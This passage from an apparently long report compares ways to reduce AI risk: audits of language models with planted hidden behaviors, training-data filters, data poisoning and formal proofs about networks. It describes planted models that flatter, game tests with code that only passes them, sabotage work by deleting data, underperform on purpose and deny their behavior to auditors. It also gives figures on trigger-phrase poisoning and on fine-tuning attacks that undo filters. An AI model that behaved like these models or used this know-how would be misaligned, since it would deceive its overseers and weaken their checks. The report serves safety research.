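A second agent, which was told what behavior to look for, built evaluations that distinguished models with the behavior from those without it in 88% of runs. A third held hundreds of probing conversations and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but people had to read many suspicious transcripts to pick them out. The agents worked on different models, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 88% and 13% suggests that testing for a named defect is much easier than searching for an unknown one.

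### Fourteen behaviors and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on one model can't show how well it works on different kinds of defect. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and code written only to pass the tests. They planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

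Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on conversations then confessed to the behavior on about 9% of test prompts, compared with 51% for models trained on documents. The researchers therefore trained the models to deny it, using two methods. The weaker method used only examples of good denials, while the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what not to do. Combining the two ways of planting each of the 14 behaviors with the two ways of hiding it produced 56 models.

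The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

Every set of tools included ordinary chat. Three additional behavioral tools take the model out of its usual role: text completion has it continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's message instead of the reply, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with words the investigator chose. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts for the tool and runs them all. Investigators who had Petri, Anthropic's automated red-teaming agent, got summaries of its 50 most suspicious conversations with the model under investigation.

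There were five internal tools, two of them forms of steering:

- **Sparse autoencoders**, as in the earlier audit.
- **The logit lens**, which translates activations from partway through the computation into the words they would produce at the end.
- **Activation oracles**, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Steering**, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the answers in some direction. One version pushed toward honesty, the other toward confession. The investigator saw both the normal and the steered answer.

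| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues' figures for the four groups of models imply that the five internal tools averaged about the same as chat alone. Since honesty steering did so badly, the other four must have averaged a little over 38%. The best behavioral tools therefore did much better than the typical internal tool. Scaffolded text completion cut the share of missed behaviors from 64.5% to 42%, a factor of about 1.5. If all the behaviors caused equal harm and developers could fix every one they found, risk would fall by the same factor, far less than the tenfold step between integrity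 levels.

These averages combine very different results for different behaviors. Chat was enough to find flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, which show up in ordinary answers. The other tools mattered more for behaviors that appear only in certain contexts. One model, trained on documents and with the weaker denial training, was biased against AI regulation. Investigators with chat alone found this bias in 1 of 16 audits, those with sparse autoencoders in 8, and those with activation oracles in 14. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15. The autoencoders showed features related to regulation, so the investigator knew what to ask about.

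No internal tool helped with models that praised everything Anthropic researchers showed them but treated everyone else normally. Most of these tools read activations from 50 general questions, which probably gave no hint that an Anthropic researcher was asking. With scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write user messages, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

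Behavioral tools are not always the most effective. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game in which behavioral access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

AuditBench did not include linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's activations to tell two known cases apart, such as honest and dishonest answers. Other researchers have used probes to detect when a model with a planted trigger is misbehaving. A probe must be fitted to examples, so it is better suited to detecting a known defect than to finding an unknown one.

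### When the method of planting changes

The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers planted and hid the behavior.

| Model learned the behavior from | Denial training | Average change with an internal tool, compared with chat alone | Success with scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Weaker | less than 1 point | about 31%, averaged over both rows |
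| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points | |

The 31% is calculated from the other two figures and the overall rate of 58.0%. On the models in the last row, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A committee that saw only the first row would have ranked scaffolded text completion far ahead and considered internal tools a modest help, while one that saw only the last row would have found little reason to require any of these tools.

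Scaffolded text completion may do so well in the first two rows because it detects traces of how the defects were planted. A model trained on documents about itself is likely to produce similar content when it continues raw text. A natural defect might not come from training on such documents.

Szablewski and colleagues did a more systematic study of the effects of planting defects. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods, tuned so that, for each quirk, the resulting models showed it about equally often. Still, how easily internal tools could detect a quirk varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. Few patterns held throughout, but quirks were often harder to detect when the team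 worked them into the model's regular training instead of adding them afterward. They were generally much harder to detect in another 96 models that had learned them by imitating a quirky model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the main results leave them out.

The kind of defect affects how easily it is found and how much a technique helps, even when the same researchers plant all the defects. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports audits of 163 versions of a medical question-answering model, each with one of three biases. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. The racial bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. Steering, sparse autoencoders and a variant of the logit lens all helped with the racial bias,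 but steering lowered the investigator's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### When the model explains itself

An investigator with no internal tools can still ask the model for its reasons. Wang and colleagues found that chat alone worked best on the models that mentioned the bias most often in their written reasoning. An internal tool that seems to help may therefore only reveal what a good question would also have revealed.

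Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Pando* by controlling what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model applied a hidden rule to ten facts, such as the car's price and color. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

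| What the investigator had | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| No AI investigator, only a program that searches for rules | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

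Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, was the most useful internal tool, and its benefit hardly depended on what the model said about itself. The model's own explanation was the most useful addition when it was truthful, but it was harmful when it was false. The ranking of the two therefore depends on whether the model is honest about its reasons, which is often what an auditor is trying to find out.

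Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps the steps of a computation) did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching mostly reflected whether a fact influenced the decision, while the other methods mostly reflected which facts were present.

The last row of the table weakens the case for inspecting a model's internals. The program in that row was given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. It did almost as well as relevance patching on the models with false explanations. An auditor who knows what form a defect takes may therefore gain much of the benefit of an internal tool without using one.

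### Good evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output alone contained evidence of the planted behavior. Several tools that did well on this test did not make the investigator more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. On the models that were easiest to audit, this lowered the investigator's score by 11 percentage points compared with chat alone. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others.

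The investigator could also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. For a model that wrote code only to pass the tests, the sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not identify the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may narrow the gap, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models.

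A person reading transcripts can sometimes catch planted defects that an automated audit misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releases. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. Petri, an automated auditing tool, then held about 2,100 conversations with each saboteur and each of two benign models. Its overall scores and summary report revealed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts correctly classified all five models within two hours.

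The evaluation had already produced incriminating transcripts of the other two saboteurs, and nearly all the individual summaries of them were correct. The agent missed this evidence when it combined thousands of results, because the benign models also misbehaved at times. Treutlein and colleagues note that Petri would have succeeded by itself if the saboteurs' scores had been compared with those of the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. The same evaluation therefore caught one saboteur or three depending on who read the results, so a rule that requires an audit would also have to specify who reads them.

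### Overlap between what tools miss

Two tools that miss different defects can find more defects together than their separate success rates suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues give figures for two behaviors, based on 64 audits per cell, that allow a rough calculation.

| | Missed with chat alone | Missed with Petri as well as chat |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 73.4% | 35.9% |
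| Withholding information to protect animals | 6.3% | 42.2% |

If the two behaviors are equally common and audits are independent, two audits with chat alone both miss the behavior 27.2% of the time, and two with Petri both miss it 15.4% of the time. One of each misses it 14.5% of the time, a little better than repeating either, even though Petri has a lower success rate than chat across all the models. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviors to illustrate the contrast, and both tools test only behavior.

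There is less evidence on combining behavioral and internal tools. For the bias against regulation and the favoritism toward Anthropic, a scaffolded behavioral tool did at least as well as every internal one. In those two cases, adding an internal tool to the best behavioral tool would have revealed little more. The result could easily differ for other defects, such as deliberate underperformance.

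Repeating an audit may add nothing. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient. They planted one flaw, such as a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction, in each of 24 copies and left eight models without a planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models for predictions. It audited every model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed models (96%).

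GPT-6 Astra's three audits of each model always agreed. It missed one of the 24 flaws, and did so in all three audits of the model containing it. If the misses had been independent, three audits would all have missed a given flaw about once in 14,000 cases. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew which three kinds to expect when they wrote it, so it might do much worse on a fourth kind.

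Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two clean neural networks, and it described the networks hardly any better than it had from their predictions alone. They did not compare hit rates with and without internal access.

### False alarms

A tool that reports every possible defect will never miss one, so false alarms need to be counted too. An investigator in AuditBench can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, because the success rate doesn't penalize them. Some guesses scored as wrong may be correct, since the original Llama model has quirks of its own. *Distill to Detect* (2026) gives an investigator credit only for naming the exact hidden preference, such as one for owls, not for reporting that a model "seems biased". This prevents vague guesses from succeeding but doesn't count false alarms on clean models.

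Whether a tool is useful can depend on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden defect, and an audit catches half of the defective models but also flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 100 models, it correctly flags five and wrongly flags nine. The developer then has to investigate 14 models to find the five defective ones, or delay all 14.

Treutlein and colleagues included two clean models, and their auditor flagged neither. It also caught all three saboteurs. With so few models, the error rates could still be high. By the method used for failure-free tests, the 95% upper confidence limits are 78% for the false-alarm rate and 63% for the miss rate.

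Liu and Yang have much better data, from 96 audits in which GPT-6 Astra made 1,089 reports of problems that a program could check, or about 11 per audit. 60% of these reports failed the check under criteria set in advance. Most of the failed reports described steps in the model's predictions that were real but small, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all. An audit therefore produced on average about 1.7 false reports if small steps count as problems, or 6.8 if they don't. A hospital could handle that many if a program can check them, as it could here. Reports about a language model's hidden motives would take much longer to check.

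None of these studies compares how often internal and behavioral tools raise false alarms on models without planted defects. The false leads from honesty steering suggest the differences could be large.

### Are planted defects like natural ones?

Planted defects might be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually plant them by training the model briefly on one subject, and earlier work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite shows that this leaves readable traces in the activations. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made quirks harder for internal tools to detect, which supports this worry.

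Planted defects might also be unusually hard to find. AuditBench's models learned to deny their behavior under pressure, whereas OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o flattered people openly. Planting a defect can also damage a model in ways that hinder an audit. Wang and colleagues found that, in 80 of the models from *Pando*, conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. They then retrained the models to follow the same rules by a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

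That complicates Zhong and colleagues' argument that a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real one. If planting the rule made it harder to read, the tool might do better on an undamaged model. Wang and colleagues' evidence is correlational and mixed. Among their medical models, the less damaged ones revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias. So no simple correction can convert a tool's hit rate on planted defects into its hit rate on natural ones.

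Sometimes a model has a defect that nobody meant to plant, or lacks the one it is supposed to have. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audits and found that in about 20% of them the model had added an invented user message to its own answer. They traced this to errors in the data for the stronger denial training, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an investigator who finds no planted behavior in one of the other six may be partly right.

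Researchers have made some progress on making planted defects realistic. Szablewski and colleagues match how often models show a quirk and work the quirk into regular training. Wang and colleagues recommend teaching the behavior through comparisons of better and worse answers, then moving the weights partway back toward the original model. In one example, undoing a fifth of the weight change did not make the planted bias any rarer. These methods remove some known artifacts, but they can't show that the remaining defect resembles a natural one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones.

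Developers could test this with defects they discovered only after release. They could keep the faulty version and have investigators with different tools audit it blind, alongside versions without the defect. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would be an obvious candidate, although the audit would not be blind for any AI investigator that had learned about the episode in training.

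## Experiments that change the training data

Investigators can look for a planted defect because it is already in the model. A data control, such as keeping papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, leaves nothing in the finished model for them to find. Researchers can't tell from that model alone what it would have learned from the papers, so to measure the control's effect they have to train a second model with the papers included and compare the two.

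### A ratio instead of a miss probability

Suppose two models differ only in whether their developers used a certain data control. For each defect *i*, let *c*ᵢ be the harm it causes in the model trained with the control, divided by the harm it causes in the model trained without it. If users get dangerous instructions from the first model 20 times per million conversations and from the second 100 times, and each case does equal harm, the ratio is 0.2. With *v*ᵢ again standing for the share of the original risk that comes from defect *i*,

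remaining risk fraction = *v*₁*c*₁ + *v*₂*c*₂ + *v*₃*c*₃ + … + *n*,

where *n* is the risk from defects that only the model trained with the control has, as a fraction of the original total. This is the remaining failure fraction, weighted by harm, with *c*ᵢ in place of the miss probability. In principle, a committee could use it to compare a data filter with a test.

Unlike a miss probability, *c*ᵢ can be greater than 1, because removing training data may make a model behave worse. The benefit of a filter also depends on what developers do afterward. Suppose a filter cuts a defect's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 10,000. The developers then run 1,000 random tests and fix the defect if it shows up. Without the filter, the tests miss the defect 37% of the time and leave an average failure rate of 0.00037. With the filter, they miss it 90% of the time and leave 0.00009. If the developers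 would run those tests anyway, adding the filter cuts the average failure rate that remains by a factor of only about four.

Training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data will differ somewhat. Comparing a single pair of models can therefore give a misleading result, but training more pairs costs more money.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on text related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific text. Each run took about five days on 128 specialized chips.

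The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that another model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small classifier then selects which of the others to keep. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document that contains two or more terms. On a set of labeled documents, the list alone caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of those it flagged were harmless. Even when both stages cover all the data, filtering adds less than 1% to the computation used for training.

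| Filter | Documents removed (main stage, final stage) | Biology test, multiple choice | Biology test, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with classifier in the final stage | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filters did little or no damage to general ability, but it is less clear how much dangerous knowledge they removed. Guessing scores 25% on either biology test, so only points above 25% can reflect knowledge. With the strict filter, the model kept 58% of those points on the multiple-choice test (10.4 of 18.0), but none when it had to judge each option without seeing the others. Some of its points on the multiple-choice test may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark.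 O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but some clues may have survived.

On one test, the model trained with the strict filter also showed more knowledge than the model trained with the lenient one, and on the other test it showed less. With only one model per filter, these small differences could be due to chance, so a committee could not conclude from them that the strict filter deserves a higher grade.

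*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares pairs of models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool, but did not say what share of documents the filter removed. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code and prose. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. They also chose the filter's threshold from several after seeing how each traded safety against usefulness, which may make the result look a little better than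 it would on a fresh test.

Chen and colleagues' results show that ranking filters by how well they recognize harmful documents can lead to picking the wrong one. They first scored several classifiers on artificial documents. The best, which used the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller one scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried it as a second step after the small one. This two-step filter failed, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter. The small classifier alone worked well. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real training data.

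*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures the effect of filtering in computing power. Its method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. For a model with 1.8 billion weights, the paper reports a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine, the subject filtered out. It also reports that filtering works better on larger models. If that holds for the largest models, small experiments will underestimate what a filter can do. But a slowdown in learning medicine can't be converted into a share of test questions or of harm, so this result can't be compared with those of the other two experiments.

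### What attackers can undo

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after the main training and scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. The two did about equally well on ordinary questions but had different weaknesses under attack.

| What the attacker does | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
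|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on unrelated encyclopedia text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Trains it on papers about dangerous biology | Largely holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Trains it on such papers and supplies the passage | Fails | Fails |

Each method does worse than the other against at least one attack, so a committee can't rank them without knowing what attackers will do. Using both covers the first three rows, which is a better reason to combine them than their average scores.

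The resistance to further training is limited. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the biology papers and other material in the benchmark cost over $200,000 to prepare. They are less worried about attackers who look up the answer and put it in the prompt, because a person who can find the right passage may not need the model.

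Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two experiments in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text, then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones, so *c*ᵢ was above 1 for those attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a tendency, such as rudeness, from almost anywhere in its training data. A model may also need to recognize harmful text to avoid producing it. If so, a filter against weapons knowledge and a filter against abusive language belong in different places in any ranking, even if they use the same software.

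Adding data can backfire too. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to contain false information and mixed them into the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They think the false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning, unlike the dangerous knowledge that filters target, is a deliberate attack on the model. An attacker plants documents that teach the model to misbehave, often only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary evaluations are unlikely to include the phrase, so they miss nearly all such defects. A control that keeps the documents out would therefore add more to those evaluations than its effect on the overall failure rate suggests.

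*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. A limit on the percentage of untrusted data could therefore stop the attack on a small model but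 allow it on a large one.

How much data a developer must check depends heavily on how many poisoned documents an attack needs. If an attacker had to plant 0.1% of the documents, a random sample of about 3,000 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, however large the training set. If the attacker needed only 250 documents, the developer would have to sample 1.2% of the whole set for the same chance. That would be 4.9 million of the 410 million documents in the main training set used by O'Brien and colleagues, and ten times as many for a set ten times as large.

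Detecting the attack does not by itself stop it. A 1.2% sample contains three of the 250 documents on average, and if the developer deletes only those three, the attack will probably still succeed with the other 247. The sample is useful only if it prompts a wider search, for example if a reader notices the trigger phrase and searches for it in the rest of the data. Gibberish is easy to notice, but readers may miss more subtle documents, and then they would have no reason to search further.

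A filter that protects a model only by deleting poisoned documents has to leave fewer than the attack needs. If an attacker plants 500, the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that a filter that catches half of them does not stop the attack, because 250 remain, but one that catches 80% does, because only 100 remain. Against 2,500 documents, the 80% filter also fails, because 500 get through. The ratio *c*ᵢ is therefore close to either 1 or 0, depending on both the filter's catch rate and how many documents the attacker plants.

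Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They did not test whether defects planted in the main stage survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the attack. They also tested only simple misbehavior, and an attack that makes an AI agent sabotage a particular task might need many more documents.

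### Correcting wrong labels

Developers of image classifiers and medical models more often worry about honest mistakes in the labels. Researchers have measured three effects of label checking: how many wrong labels it finds, how many remain after correction, and how often the retrained model is wrong. Only the last measurement can give the ratio *c*ᵢ.

Wrong labels are easier to find when researchers have added them deliberately. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports how often its method rates a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, the method does so 99.3% of the time for labels that the researchers changed at random, but 91.2% of the time for mistakes made by people. It therefore gets about 12 times as many of these comparisons wrong when the errors are human. People tend to confuse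 similar things, such as two kinds of tree, and those mistakes look plausible to a model as well.

Correction can also add errors. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), a rival to the proposed method raised the share of wrong labels from 19% to 29.9% on a set of news articles. The proposed method reduced the share from about 40% to 32% in data that language models had labeled. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) ranks methods by the share of wrong labels they miss, assuming that relabeling errors affect all methods equally. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it cannot show whether using one of them leads to a better model.

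*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that correcting labels raised the trained model's accuracy by about 3% in relative terms. The effect on the error rate depends on the initial accuracy. An increase from 80% to 82.4% would cut the error rate by about an eighth, while an increase from 95% to 97.9% would cut it by more than half. Both reductions are far smaller than tenfold.

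Label errors can also occur in the test set, where they distort the measured error rate. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition, separates this effect from that of training errors by correcting the test labels first and the training labels second. In two collections where fewer than 1% of the training samples had errors, retraining on corrected labels brought negligible further improvement. A developer who had corrected both sets at once might have credited the training data with an improvement that came from correcting the test labels. The result also suggests that a label check helps much less with a carefully labeled data set than with a messy one, so its grade would have to depend on the quality of the data.

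### Lower than it would have been, higher than before

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a with-and-without comparison for a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as it extended their later training. The company traced this to security-related text in the data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. It removed both from the version it meant to release, but kept general programming tasks.

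Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the previous model, Kimi K3, and for a rival from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

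| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The change from one release to the next is the product of two ratios:

81.0 / 33.3 = (90.5 / 33.3) × (81.0 / 90.5) ≈ 2.72 × 0.90 ≈ 2.43.

The removal cut the score by a tenth, while the rest of the new training multiplied it by 2.7. If risk rises with the score, Kimi K3.1 Pro is safer than it would have been without the removal but more dangerous than its predecessor. To keep the score at the old level, Moonshot would have needed a control with a ratio of 0.37. If a regulator required only that developers filter their data, every developer could comply while each new model was more dangerous than the last.

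The removal probably had so little effect for two reasons. Writing an exploit draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. And according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more training, so the removal could not undo Kimi K3's earlier training. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the beginning.

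Comparing the model with its rivals suggests a smaller gain in safety than the with-and-without comparison does. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An attacker who finds the released model too weak can use DeepSeek's, which is also open, so the best of these models available to attackers scores 85.7% instead of 90.5%.

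Outsiders can check only part of this. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. The institutes used different tests from Moonshot's, so the 32.2% can't be compared with Moonshot's 33.3%. They could test the released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way, but to measure the effect of the removal they would also need the version trained without the removal.

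### From a test score to a probability of harm

None of these experiments measured harm. They measured how many questions a model answers or how many tasks it completes. The expected harm from misuse is roughly

number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success,

and a capability score bears mainly on the second factor. Even there, the relationship need not be proportional. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each as hard as one of Moonshot's tasks, and the attacker must succeed at all of them. With the unfiltered model, the chance of success is 0.905¹⁰, or 37%. With the released model, it is 0.81¹⁰, or 12%, so the removal prevents two-thirds of the successful attacks. Now suppose the attacker has three possible targets and needs to break into only one. The chance of success is then 99.9% with the unfiltered model and 99.3% with the released one, and the removal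 prevents almost nothing. The same two scores are consistent with either result.

The biology tests are a less direct measure of harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their benchmark tests factual knowledge and doesn't directly measure whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. To estimate that, researchers could give volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills and randomly assign them the filtered model, the unfiltered model or an ordinary search engine. The search engine matters because a filter prevents no harm if attackers can easily find the same information elsewhere. Researchers would still need to estimate how many people will try to build a weapon, which no experiment on a model can show. Test results are easier to convert into estimates of harm for accidental failures. If a medical classifier mislabels half as many scans after a label check, and the test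 scans resemble those in use, the number of wrong diagnoses should fall by about half.

### Records of where data came from

Developers can also keep records of where each part of the data came from and who changed it, or publish documentation of what a data set contains. A with-and-without training experiment cannot measure the value of either, because two developers who train on identical data will get equally good models even if only one has written down its sources. The ratio *c*ᵢ is exactly 1 until somebody uses the record to leave out a source, correct a label or trace a poisoned document.

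Researchers would therefore have to experiment on teams instead of models. They could give several teams a training set with 250 poisoned documents and tell them the trigger phrase that revealed one of them. Half the teams would also get records of each document's source. If the teams with records more often found enough of the other poisoned documents to stop the attack, the difference in success rates would give a value of *c*ᵢ for record-keeping. This value would apply only to attacks that somebody has already noticed, and only if the attacker's documents share a source that the records identify.

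Better documentation would also make other controls easier to assess. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, what method it used or how it judged the result.

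## What proofs about neural networks cover

Unlike a data control, a proof shows how the finished model behaves. It covers every input in some set, including inputs no tester would think to try. A correct proof has a miss probability of zero for the defect it rules out, which no amount of testing can match. The amount of risk it removes depends on which inputs are in the set, what the proof establishes about them, and whether the software that produced the proof works.

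### A query and its answer

A query to a verifier consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the network's output should have. The verifier either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

Take a tiny network with two inputs and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

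ReLU, a very common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that *y* is at least −0.5. Testing can't settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

The simplest approach is to track intervals. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Therefore *y* lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method takes the worst value of each term separately even though both depend on the same inputs. A method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete.

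Straight lines give tighter bounds. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. The first ReLU in the example changes nothing, since *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, so

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5.

This is just enough. If the property had been that *y* is at least −0.4, the verifier would have had to split the query into two cases:

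- If *x*₁ is at most *x*₂, the second ReLU is zero and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂.
- If *x*₁ is larger, *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂.

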